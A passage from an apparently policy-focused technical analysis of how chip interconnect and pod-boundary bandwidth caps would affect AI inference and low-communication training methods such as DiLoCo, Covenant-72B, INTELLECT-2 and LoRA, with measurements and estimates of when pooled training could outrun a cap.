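DeepSeek's user speeds come from Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), which covers 24 hours of real traffic. Dividing output by user speed gives the batch size. The H100 result is from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), a benchmark with 2,000-token prompts. The Huawei result is from *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

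The H100s produced about 50% more tokens per chip than DeepSeek's H800s, but this difference does not measure the effect of the cap, because DeepSeek was handling the varying demand of real users while LMSYS could keep its chips fully loaded. Zhao and colleagues write that when serving users, DeepSeek sends its expert traffic entirely through the InfiniBand cards, because passing it on over NVLink would take up computing units. At 1,850 tokens per second and 11 MB per token, each chip sends about 21 GB/s, less than half of what its card can carry. The NVLink cut therefore made little difference to the largest flow of data in DeepSeek's decoding. It matters more for tensor parallelism, which DeepSeek can still use for faster replies.

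The H20 has slow arithmetic but full NVLink bandwidth, the reverse of the H800. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company Ant Group serves DeepSeek-R1 on H20s. Prefill runs on single servers of eight H20s, each of which processes 16,500 input tokens per second. LMSYS reached 52,300 per server on H100s with shorter prompts. In decoding, the H800 produces about 2.6 times as many tokens per chip as the H20, even though its NVLink is less than half as fast. For serving many users inexpensively, the cut in computing speed therefore seems to have reduced throughput more than the cut in NVLink bandwidth.

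These results also weaken Somala's claim that the H20 delivers 20% more tokens per second at its peak than an H100 and has 25% lower latency at small batch sizes. With DeepSeek's model and large batches, the H100s produced almost four times as many tokens per chip as the H20s. Differences in prompts and software account for some of that gap. But Zhang and colleagues found that the H20 runs short of computing power at large batches, so its advantage probably applies mainly to small batches and models with large KV caches.

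The H20's one disadvantage in links is that its servers have four 400 Gb/s network cards for eight chips, half as many as DeepSeek's H800 servers. Zhang and colleagues compared decoding groups of 16 and 32 H20s. About half of the expert traffic stayed on NVLink in the smaller group, compared with only a quarter in the larger one. The larger group was 5% faster with eight requests per chip, because each chip read fewer experts from memory, but 13% slower with 32 requests per chip, because more data had to cross the network. Placing experts that are often used together on the same server improved performance by about 5%. An operator can reduce the effect of slow links between servers by choosing a smaller group, provided the model still fits.

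### What slower links cost

No comparison between H800s, H20s and H100s isolates the effect of the links, because the chips, software and requests also differ. Measurements of how heavily inference uses its links give partial evidence of that effect. In *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026), A100s with tensor parallelism reached about 250 GB/s over NVLink during prefill and 150 GB/s during decoding, out of a nominal 600 GB/s. Decoding was limited by startup times rather than bandwidth.

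The measured rate for prefill was also less than half the nominal bandwidth, but the nominal figure counts both directions. If the measured rates count only one, as communication benchmarks often do, prefill was already close to the limit of 300 GB/s. An A800, with 200 GB/s in each direction, would then slow prefill but leave enough bandwidth for decoding.

*A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) reports that eight chips spend up to 49% of prefill time and up to 19% of decoding time on all-reduces. Under the formula for exposed communication, cutting bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s would make prefill up to 61% slower and decoding up to 24% slower. The real slowdown should be smaller, particularly in decoding, because the cap does not lengthen startup times.

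Topcu and colleagues varied only the link bandwidth in simulations of Llama 3.1 405B on eight chips, using a simulator they had checked against real hardware. Doubling the link speed reduced the time to the first token by 34%, so returning to the slower speed would increase the wait by about half. For the gain to be that large, communication must have taken up at least two thirds of the time at the slower speed, which makes this setup unusually dependent on its links. With pipeline parallelism, links of only 32 GB/s added less than 0.5% to the time. Pipeline parallelism does not speed up individual replies, but it lets an operator whose chips have capped bandwidth serve many users efficiently.

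In Liu's calculation for 16 H20s, the effect of lower link bandwidth also depends on how much communication overlaps with other work. One decoding step for 64 requests with 8,192 tokens each takes 19.7 milliseconds of memory access, 3.0 of computing and 8.9 of communication, of which 4.0 is startup time. If the link bandwidth fell by half, the step would take 15% longer with no overlap but the same time with perfect overlap, because memory access would still be the slowest part.

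Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* that current NVLink networks are faster than inference requires. They fitted a model of communication to measurements on H100s and applied it to decoding with DeepSeek-V3. In the model, slower links increased output per dollar by up to 27%, because the operator could spend the savings on more chips. A buyer of export-tier chips gets this benefit only if the manufacturer charges less for them. Choi and colleagues also expect computing speed and memory bandwidth to grow faster than link bandwidth in NVIDIA's Rubin generation, which could make link bandwidth scarce again.

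### Racks of 72 chips and servers of eight

The measurements that come closest to testing pod size compare GPUs of the same generation in two arrangements. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis ran DeepSeek-R1 on a GB200 rack, where 72 chips share NVLink, and on B200 servers, where only eight do. Between servers, each B200 has 50 GB/s of bandwidth in one direction, an eighteenth of its NVLink speed. The table gives tokens per second per chip, counting input and output together.

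| Tokens per second per user | GB200 rack | B200 servers | Rack's output relative to servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | 1.15 |
| 60 | 11,017 | 9,185 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | 2.2 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | 3.3 |
| 200 | 432 | 332 | 1.3 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | 0.97 |

The B200 test used several servers together, but no decoding group that shared experts had more than eight chips. It therefore resembles a set of eight-chip pods with an outside connection fast enough to move KV caches. Such pods lose little when each user receives 25 to 60 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. The rack has its greatest advantage at 125 tokens per second, where it can spread the experts over 32 chips and still exchange tokens quickly. At 200 and above, batches are small and even the rack works best with groups of eight chips.

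Other workloads shift these boundaries. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs GB200 NVL72* uses a 1.6-trillion-parameter model and recorded sessions of coding agents. At 110 tokens per second per user, the B200s produced 14% more tokens per chip than the GB200 NVL72 rack. At 169 tokens per second, the rack produced 80% more per chip than the B200s, and at 227 the two were almost equal.

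A large performance gap between a rack and a server does not always come from the number of linked chips. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, the rack's peak was 3.1 times that of a single B200 server, but the rack used only eight chips for decoding at that peak. Running prefill on other chips probably explains part of the gain.

Software can affect single-user speed more than the rack does. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that TileRT, a program that avoids most startup delays, ran the Chinese model GLM-5 at 340 tokens per second on eight B200s, compared with 181 for the best earlier result, which used a newer 72-chip rack. TileRT can handle only one request at a time, so this speed is expensive.

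### Moving the KV cache between machines

Large operators often run prefill and decoding on separate machines, as DeepSeek does, so that a long prompt doesn't hold up answers to other users. The prefill machine then has to send the KV cache to the decoding machine. *Beyond the Buzz* (Mitra, Borkar and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study from NVIDIA, calculates the bandwidth each chip needs by dividing the cache size by the prefill time and by the number of chips that hold separate parts of the cache. It concludes that ordinary data center networks are fast enough.

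A per-chip cap hardly affects this traffic. One of Ant Group's prefill servers processes 16,500 tokens per second. At 70 KB per token, it has to send about 1.2 GB/s, or 145 MB/s per chip. This is less than 1% of what each chip's share of the network cards can carry.

A tight boundary cap stops it almost completely. The next table shows how long the KV cache for a 100,000-token prompt takes to cross different connections.

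| Model | Size of the cache | At 50 GB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.0 GB | 0.14 seconds | 2 hours | 16 hours |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 33 GB | 0.7 seconds | 9 hours | 3 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52 GB | 1 second | 14 hours | 5 days |

The text of the prompt is only about 200 KB, so it crosses a 1 MB/s link in 0.2 seconds. The operator would therefore send the text into the pod and run both prefill and decoding there. This reduces output only slightly if the pod has enough chips to separate the two phases. In a smaller pod, the same chips have to do both. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA compared 11 GPUs that each handled both phases with seven for prefill and four for decoding. Separating the phases produced 10.3% more output, so running both on the same chips would reduce output by about 9%.

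A closed pod also makes it harder to divide chips between prefill and decoding as demand changes. In Mitra and colleagues' simulations of DeepSeek-R1, 3.5 prefill chips per decoding chip worked well when users accepted slow answers, and 0.5 worked well when they wanted fast ones. A large data center can reassign chips, but an eight-chip pod has few ways to split them because each phase needs enough chips to hold the whole model.

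Stored KV caches create another difficulty. When a user continues a conversation, the operator can load the old cache instead of processing the text again. In DeepSeek's 24 hours of traffic, 56.3% of input tokens came from caches on disk. Coding agents depend on them even more. In SemiAnalysis's recorded sessions, the median input has 140,000 tokens, and a perfect cache could supply 99.2% of them. A pod with that cache would have to process only about 1,100 new tokens, while a pod without it would have to process all 140,000, or 125 times as many. A pod under a boundary cap therefore needs its own storage, and the operator has to send returning users to the pod that holds their conversation.

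### How many linked chips a set needs

Running a model requires at least enough chips to hold its parameters and its users' KV caches in memory. DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 336 GB at four bits per parameter, and a hundred conversations of 100,000 tokens each add 703 GB. Four Rubin GPUs, with 1,152 GB in total, could hold both. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes that more memory per chip makes the system smaller, but larger models can use up that gain.

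Beyond this minimum, more linked chips mainly help serve many users quickly. In the DeepSeek-R1 test, the rack's output per chip was highest with decoding groups of only four chips, at 18 tokens per second per user. At 91 tokens per second per user, the best setup used 32 chips for decoding and 12 for prefill, a total of 44 in a closed pod. Huawei reports the same 2,400 tokens per second per chip for 144 linked chips and for 384, although the larger system divided the work differently. The table combines these results into rough estimates for current models. The per-chip cap cuts NVLink bandwidth by about half, and the boundary cap lets only text through.

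| Use | Effect of the per-chip cap | Effect of the boundary cap | Linked chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that fits on one chip | None | About 10% less output if the chip must handle both phases | 1 |
| Many users at up to 60 tokens per second each | Small | Small | 4 to 16 |
| Many users at 75 to 175 tokens per second each | Higher cost per token | Up to about four times less output in pods of eight, little loss in pods of 44 or more | About 44 |
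| One user at the highest possible speed | Small, because startup times dominate | None | 8 |
| Long prompts with a fast first token | Up to about 60% longer wait | None if prefill stays in the pod | 8 or more |
| Long agent sessions | Small if the cache is nearby | Needs storage in every pod | Depends on memory |

Scher and Thiergart's example of 128 chips per pod would therefore allow all of these uses. If a regulator chose eight instead, most current models could still be served inexpensively, but fast answers for many users would cost several times more. In return, each pod could do only a sixteenth as much training in the same time.

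## Experiments in training with little communication

A limit on bandwidth between pods slows training because copies of a model in different pods normally exchange a full gradient at every step. Machine-learning researchers have been testing methods in which groups of chips train alone for dozens or hundreds of steps before exchanging updates, often in compressed form. The researchers mostly want to combine chips in distant data centers and keep training when some chips fail, but their results are also the basis for the main technical objection to such limits.

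### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, designed it for groups of chips with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. Every group holds a full copy of the model and has its own share of the training data. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All groups start from the same shared parameters.
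2. Each group trains alone for *H* steps with AdamW, a standard algorithm for turning gradients into changes to the parameters.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the shared starting point, and the groups average these differences.
4. A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, uses the average to update the shared parameters, which then go out to all groups.

If *θ* stands for the shared starting point and *θ*₁ to *θ*ₘ for the parameters that *M* groups have reached, the average difference is

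[(*θ* − *θ*₁) + … + (*θ* − *θ*ₘ)] / *M*.

Suppose one parameter starts at 10, and two groups move it to 8 and 6. The differences are 2 and 4, which average 3. Simple averaging would set the parameter to 7. The outer optimizer treats the 3 as a gradient and adds momentum, a share of the corrections from earlier rounds. If those corrections were in the same direction, the parameter moves further. Douillard and colleagues tried several outer optimizers and got the best results with a variant called Nesterov momentum.

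The list of differences has one entry per parameter, so it is as large as a gradient. All of the saving comes from sending it once every *H* steps. DiLoCo doesn't reduce traffic within each group, because the chips that share a copy of the model still exchange data in every layer. It therefore helps with a boundary cap but does little about a per-chip cap.

### Sending less and waiting less

With plain DiLoCo, the links sit idle for most of a round and then carry everything at once while the chips wait. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and exchanged one fragment at a time, which lowers the peak load on the links. Groups kept training while a fragment was in transit and merged the result a step or more later. In a test with a 500-million-parameter model,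 delays of up to ten steps raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.2%. The groups also sent each entry as a 4-bit number.

Their accounting of memory shows that a group has to store the parameters and two running averages for AdamW, at four bytes each, or 12 bytes per parameter. Plain DiLoCo adds another eight bytes for the outer optimizer, although Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of that in the host processors' memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, eight H100s with a total of 640 GB could hold at most 53 billion parameters for training, before counting activations. DeepSeek-R1 would need 8 TB. More compact number formats would lower these figures, but small pods still limit the size of the model that DiLoCo can train, however fast the links between them.

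Stronger compression leaves out most of the entries. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo, which divides the list of differences into blocks of 4,096 entries and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each entry sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 65,536 bits, at two bytes per entry, to 896, a factor of 73. The paper's figure of more than 146 fits a comparison with four-byte entries. The group stores what it has left out and adds it to the next round's differences, so a small but persistent correction eventually gets through.

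This stored remainder may explain why results on compression seem to conflict. Streaming DiLoCo did clearly worse when Douillard and colleagues set some of the entries to zero. In Google's later work on Decoupled DiLoCo, four-bit entries worked, but two-bit and one-bit entries reduced quality unacceptably. SparseLoCo removes 98% of the entries and uses two-bit values for the rest, and a large model still trained successfully.

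In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let groups train at different speeds. A central program on ordinary processors holds the shared parameters. It collects a fragment from whichever groups are ready, waits briefly for others, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A failed group gets a weight of zero and catches up later.

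The main purpose of training in decoupled groups is reliability. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, an ordinary cluster that could continue with fewer chips spent 58% of its time on useful work. With eight decoupled groups, the figure was 88%. A regulator who finds and disconnects one pod might therefore no longer stop an illicit training run. The groups can also use different generations of chips, and new groups can join partway through.

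### The experiments by model size

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary data-parallel training at nine model sizes, from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. The table lists its largest test with the other main experiments. "Data saved" is how much less data each group sends than if it sent a full gradient, at two bytes per entry, in every step.

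| Experiment | Parameters | Groups | Steps between exchanges | Data saved | Quality compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 150 million | 8 | 500 | 500-fold | Slightly better |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 1 billion | 2 | 100 | 400-fold | Equal |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 | 24 | About 100-fold | About equal |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 4 | 30 | 30-fold | Loss 0.3% higher |
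| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 100 | 200-fold | No direct comparison |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | Up to 20 | 30 | 2,200-fold | No direct comparison |

In the 2023 experiment, training with eight groups reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computation. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token, roughly as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. Ordinary training reached 14.72 when it made eight times as many updates with smaller batches, but this took eight times as long.

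Going from eight groups to 64 took eight times as much text and computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The model was very small, and a larger one might have made better use of the extra text. Still, the result suggests that a hundred pods may not do a hundred times as much useful training as one.

Douillard and colleagues also varied the number of steps between exchanges from 50 to 2,000. Perplexity was 2.9% higher at 1,000 steps than at 50, which corresponds to about 1% higher loss. Scher and Thiergart's switch has 48-hour intervals, so two pods misusing it would have to train separately for about 17,000 steps at a time, more than eight times the longest interval in this experiment. This would probably reduce quality more, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

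Streaming DiLoCo's main test used a model with 1 billion parameters. After 250 billion tokens, the model had the same loss as with ordinary training, and the two groups of chips had exchanged 11 TB of data instead of 4,418 TB. Over a 1 Gb/s link, the run would take just under nine hours, compared with 46 days for ordinary training.

Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 58.7. Mixture-of-experts models gave similar results. The paper mentions one contrary finding, by Acker and colleagues, whose variant of DiLoCo was already worse than ordinary training during pre-training. Google DeepMind (2026) has also used the decoupled method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections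 of 2 to 5 Gb/s.

### What splitting a run costs

Charles and colleagues provide the best evidence on efficiency because they tuned DiLoCo and ordinary training separately at each model size up to 2.4 billion parameters. The groups exchanged differences every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than that of ordinary training.

| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
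|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

These small percentages matter because reducing loss by even 1% takes a lot of computation. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, loss falls with the number of parameters to the power of 0.0953, and computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Ordinary training with about 20% less computation would therefore reach a loss 1.1% higher. By the same conversion, training with eight groups wasted more than half of its computation at 35 million parameters, and training with four groups wasted about 6% at 10 billion.

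Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. Their data clearly support this up to 2.4 billion parameters, but the trend is less certain beyond that. With four groups, the losses they report are 0.26%, 0.27% and 0.29% above ordinary training at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion parameters, so the gap had stopped shrinking. They did not tune the two largest models individually, which may explain why.

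The comparison also makes DiLoCo look somewhat better than it should. When Charles and colleagues ran it with a single group, which saves no communication, it beat ordinary training at every size. The outer optimizer evidently helps by itself, and a developer with a normal cluster could use it too. Compared with this single-group version, splitting the 10-billion-parameter run among four groups wasted nearly 10% of the computation, rather than the 6% found by comparing it with ordinary training.

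Exchanging less often raised the loss, but the increase was smaller in larger models. The best batch size grew with roughly the cube root of the number of groups, so eight groups could use a batch about twice as large as a single group could. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same text and therefore fewer exchanges, which helps when training over a slow link.

### Covenant-72B

The largest training run in these papers, Covenant-72B, took place over the internet. It was open to anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain. A validator program tested whether each submitted update improved the model. Up to 20 groups contributed to each round, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

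In each round, the groups trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, then took an average of 70 seconds to exchange and apply their updates, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, reached 82% because each exchange took more than eight minutes, even though its model was a seventh of the size.

Lidin and colleagues give these times for links of at most 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, but the times and speeds are inconsistent. Each update is about 2 GB and would take 145 seconds to upload at 110 Mb/s. Each group also has to download the other groups' updates, and 19 of these would take about ten minutes at 500 Mb/s. The participants' connections were probably faster than this, so the run is weaker evidence about slow links than it first seems.

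The model has 72.7 billion parameters and saw about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this makes

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion = 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

The participants pooled their chips to train a model that would have taken an isolated set of eight such GPUs more than two years at 40% utilization. Fixed sets are meant to prevent this kind of pooling, but a bandwidth limit that allowed connections as fast as the participants' would not have stopped it.

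The model's quality is harder to judge, because Lidin and colleagues did not train the same model in an ordinary cluster. They compared it with two models of similar size trained in conventional clusters, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360 K2. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5% for K2. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, it scored 80.6%, against 84.3% and 82.9%. Covenant-72B was trained on less text than the other two, which counts in its favor. But its MMLU score was only 62.5% before a final phase of training on selected, higher-quality data, so part of the result is weak evidence about the method of exchange. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest standard for 2026.

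Two earlier training runs over the internet did much worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, below the 41.7% of a smaller LLaMA-2 model. Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, scored 24.2%, about the same as random guessing on questions with four options. Consilience used a different algorithm that exchanges compressed data at every step.

### The distance to frontier training

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Training Covenant-72B took about 1/200 of that many operations. The gap between it and any particular Claude model can't be calculated from Kaplan's statement, since "under 10²⁶" could mean half that number or a tenth of it.

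DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about seven times as much computation as Covenant-72B, Llama 3.1 405B about 80 times, and GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly 140 times. But training runs over the internet are growing too. INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations in 2024, so the record for runs with the same kind of periodic exchange rose eightfold in a little over a year.

Kaplan also attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If algorithms keep improving, a run the size of Covenant-72B will produce a more capable model each year, even if nobody manages a larger run. A regulator who worries about a fixed level of capability would then have less time than they would estimate from the ratio of 200 alone.

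Reaching 10²⁶ operations in the time Covenant-72B took, with groups of the same size, would require about 200 times as many groups, or several thousand. The experiments described here used at most 64 groups for a tiny model and 20 for a large one. Decoupled DiLoCo partly explains why using more groups is difficult. The groups' differences point in almost unrelated directions, so they largely cancel when averaged, and the average shrinks with the square root of the number of groups. Averaging their length and direction separately improved results considerably with 16 groups but did not consistently help with eight.

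### How far the gap between training and inference narrows

The next table applies the savings from the experiments to the earlier example of DeepSeek-R1 on pods of 72 chips, with ten-second training steps and 1.44 MB/s of text traffic. It counts only the data that leaves a pod.

| What each pod sends | Average traffic | Multiple of text traffic | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient at every step | 134 GB/s | 93,000 | Ordinary training |
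| All differences every 30 steps | 4.5 GB/s | 3,100 | About 6% of computation lost with 4 groups and 10 billion parameters |
| 4-bit differences every 100 steps | 336 MB/s | 230 | No loss with 2 groups and 1 billion parameters |
| Covenant-72B's compression every 30 steps | 61 MB/s | 42 | Competitive benchmarks at 72.7 billion parameters, no controlled test |
| Covenant-72B's compression every 300 steps | 6.1 MB/s | 4 | Untested combination |

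The gap has therefore shrunk from almost five orders of magnitude to between one and two for a method that has trained a large model. Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 10,000-fold saving when they suggested their cap. Covenant-72B achieved a 2,200-fold saving on outgoing data, so their allowance looks sensible for 2024 but perhaps too small for the coming years.

Covenant-72B reduces incoming data much less than outgoing data, because each group downloads every other group's update. With 20 groups, incoming data shrinks only about 115-fold, and the saving falls as more groups join. A cap on both directions is considerably stricter than one on outgoing data alone, unless someone outside the pods combines the updates and compresses the result again. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes DiLoCo's synchronization as still bandwidth-heavy and sensitive to slow or failing groups, and tries to avoid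 both problems by letting the groups agree only approximately.

### Are bandwidth limits losing their point?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that Streaming DiLoCo's result "undermines the core premise" of limiting interconnects, because it shows that training can work with two orders of magnitude less bandwidth. The paper adds that a violator could divide a large run into smaller tasks that each obey the limit, and that inspectors might not recognize them as parts of one job.

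This objection is convincing against the limit of 1 GB/s in the original proposal for fixed sets. Training DeepSeek-R1 with Streaming DiLoCo would need about 336 MB/s per pod, so the limit would not slow it. Google DeepMind's training run across four regions also used less than 1 GB/s.

Reducing the bandwidth needed by two orders of magnitude is not enough to meet a much tighter cap. Charles and colleagues simulated training DeepSeek-V3 with 20-second steps and uncompressed exchanges every 300 steps. The groups would need 1.7 Gb/s, or about 210 MB/s, to spend half their time computing. That is more than 200 times the 1 MB/s cap that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest and 1,700 times Scher and Thiergart's 1 Mb/s.

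Even with Covenant-72B's compression, the bandwidth limit would slow training across pods. At 1 MB/s, a pod training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would compute for five minutes and then need five hours to send its update. If computing and sending overlapped perfectly, each round would take 61 times as long as the computing alone. One pod could do 61 pods' share of the computing in that time, so pooling fewer than 61 pods would be slower than using one. At 125 KB/s, the break-even point would be about 490 pods. Accounting for the quality lost by splitting a run among so many groups would raise both figures.

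The margin holds only if nobody combines strong compression with much rarer exchanges. If updates as compressed as Covenant-72B's worked when exchanged every 300 steps, pooling would be worthwhile from about seven pods at 1 MB/s and about 50 at 125 KB/s. Larger batches would lower these pod counts further. A regulator could tighten the cap in response, but only until it slowed inference. In this example, the text alone takes 1.44 MB/s, and faster chips will produce more of it. The range of caps that block training but permit inference is therefore shrinking from both ends.

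Smaller pods would restore some of the margin, because each would produce less text, hold a smaller model and contribute less computation, but they would also make fast inference more expensive. A cap on pods does not restrict chips that were never registered or that reach the internet by another route. Rahman found in a simulation that distributed training weakens rules based on cluster size.

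## Studies of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning across slow links

In DiLoCo and its successors, every group of chips trains the model, so each has to send its corrections to the others. Reinforcement learning needs much less of this exchange because most of the chips only run the model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that bandwidth limits may not work against reinforcement learning, or against fine-tuning that changes only a small set of parameters, though they tested neither.

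### How reinforcement learning divides the work

GRPO, a common method, compares several attempts at the same problem. Inference chips generate, say, 16 answers to a math question, and a program scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If four are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct answer is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. Training chips then compute a gradient and use it to update the model's parameters, making the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. The inference chips load the new parameters and start on the next problems.

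In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate answers do the same work as chips that serve customers, so only text leaves their pods. Metering that text at the edge of a pod doesn't show whether a customer will read it or a training program will score it.

Problems that are too easy or too hard increase the amount of inference needed. If all 16 attempts at a problem are correct, or all are wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. Developers discard these groups of attempts and generate more until they have a full batch.

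### INTELLECT-2

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-2* how the startup Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way over the internet. Outside contributors generated the attempts on their own machines. The training chips stayed together in a cluster the company trusted.

Each round used 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems. If every attempt were 10,000 tokens long, the longest target length in the experiments, the text would total about 82 MB at two bytes per token. The new parameters sent to the contributors totaled 62 GB and took an average of 14 minutes to arrive, at about 590 Mb/s. Relay servers distributed copies of the parameters, so the training cluster did not have to send them to each contributor separately.

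Work continued during these transfers because contributors wrote attempts with parameters from two or more rounds earlier while the training chips worked on the previous batch. In the experiment with shorter answers, one round of training took about 22 minutes, and enough checked attempts for the next round were ready about 22 minutes after the parameters arrived. In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four rounds did not slow learning.

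Generating attempts took about 4.5 times as many operations as training on them, and made up 82% of the total. Jaghouar and colleagues expect this share to rise, because a model produces fewer correct answers to learn from when the problems are harder.

The model improved only slightly. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, a gain of less than one problem. Its score rose from 66.1% to 67.8% on a coding test and fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on a test of following instructions. The starting model, QwQ-32B, had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and Jaghouar and colleagues think that larger gains would require a better base model or better training problems. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that the exchange works over ordinary connections, but weak evidence about how much a developer can improve a model this way.

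Prime Intellect later trained INTELLECT-3, a model with 106 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on 512 H200 GPUs. The research firm Sacra mentions distributed machines for INTELLECT-2 but not for this larger run, so INTELLECT-3 adds little to the evidence about slow links.

### Sending only the parameters that changed

INTELLECT-2 sent all of its parameters every round, but later work suggests that most of them didn't need to be sent. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the changes in a reinforcement learning step disappear when the trainer rounds the parameters to the 16-bit format used for inference.

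This happens because reinforcement learning makes very small corrections. In this format, a parameter near 0.02 can change only in jumps of about 0.00012. With INTELLECT-2's settings, each correction moved a parameter by roughly 0.0000003, so it would take around 400 corrections in the same direction to produce one jump. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the parameters, in which the small corrections add up, but the inference chips need to receive only the rounded values that have changed.

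Miahi and Belilovsky's method sends only those values and their positions. It reduced traffic more than a hundredfold, and the receiving chips ended up with exactly the same parameters as a full transfer would have given them. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a similar method with about the same saving. The saving should shrink if the trainer makes several corrections between updates (INTELLECT-2 made eight), because more values will have changed.

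Miahi and Belilovsky combined the same idea with DiLoCo for cases where the training work is also spread over several sites. Across four models, the combination matched DiLoCo's results with less than a seventeenth of its traffic between trainers.

### Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead keeps updates small by leaving the model's own parameters unchanged and training a much smaller number of added ones. For a matrix of 16,384 × 16,384 parameters, for example, the developer adds two thin matrices, one of 16,384 × 16 and one of 16 × 16,384. Their product is a full-size matrix of corrections, which the chip adds to the original. The original has 268 million entries, while the two thin matrices together have 524,288, or 1/512 as many. The developer chooses the width of the thin matrices, here 16, which is called the rank. A higher rank allows more varied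 corrections but makes the update larger.

Llama 3.1 405B has seven large matrices in each of its 126 layers. At rank 16, the thin matrices for one layer have 4.95 million entries, so the whole model needs

126 × 4.95 million ≈ 623 million

added parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 1.25 GB. The full model takes up 810 GB, about 650 times as much.

LoRA also reduces the memory needed for training. At 12 bytes per parameter, full training of this model requires about 4.9 TB, which takes 61 H100s to hold. With LoRA, the unchanged model takes up 810 GB and the added parameters about 7.5 GB, which fits on 11 H100s before counting activations. A pod that can serve a model can therefore often fine-tune it too, without sending gradients outside the pod.

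Developers mostly use LoRA to adapt finished models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want researchers to investigate whether it could also work for pre-training, which would undermine bandwidth limits much more.

### What a boundary cap would still stop

The next table shows how long one update takes to leave the trainer's pod under the two caps suggested for treaties, assuming that sending only changed parameters reduces the amount of data a hundredfold.

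| Update | Size | At 1 MB/s | At 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, all parameters | 62 GB | 17 hours | 6 days |
| INTELLECT-2, changed parameters only | 0.62 GB | 10 minutes | 83 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1, all parameters | 1,342 GB | 15.5 days | 124 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, changed parameters only | 13.4 GB | 3.7 hours | 30 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B, LoRA at rank 16 | 1.25 GB | 21 minutes | 2.8 hours |

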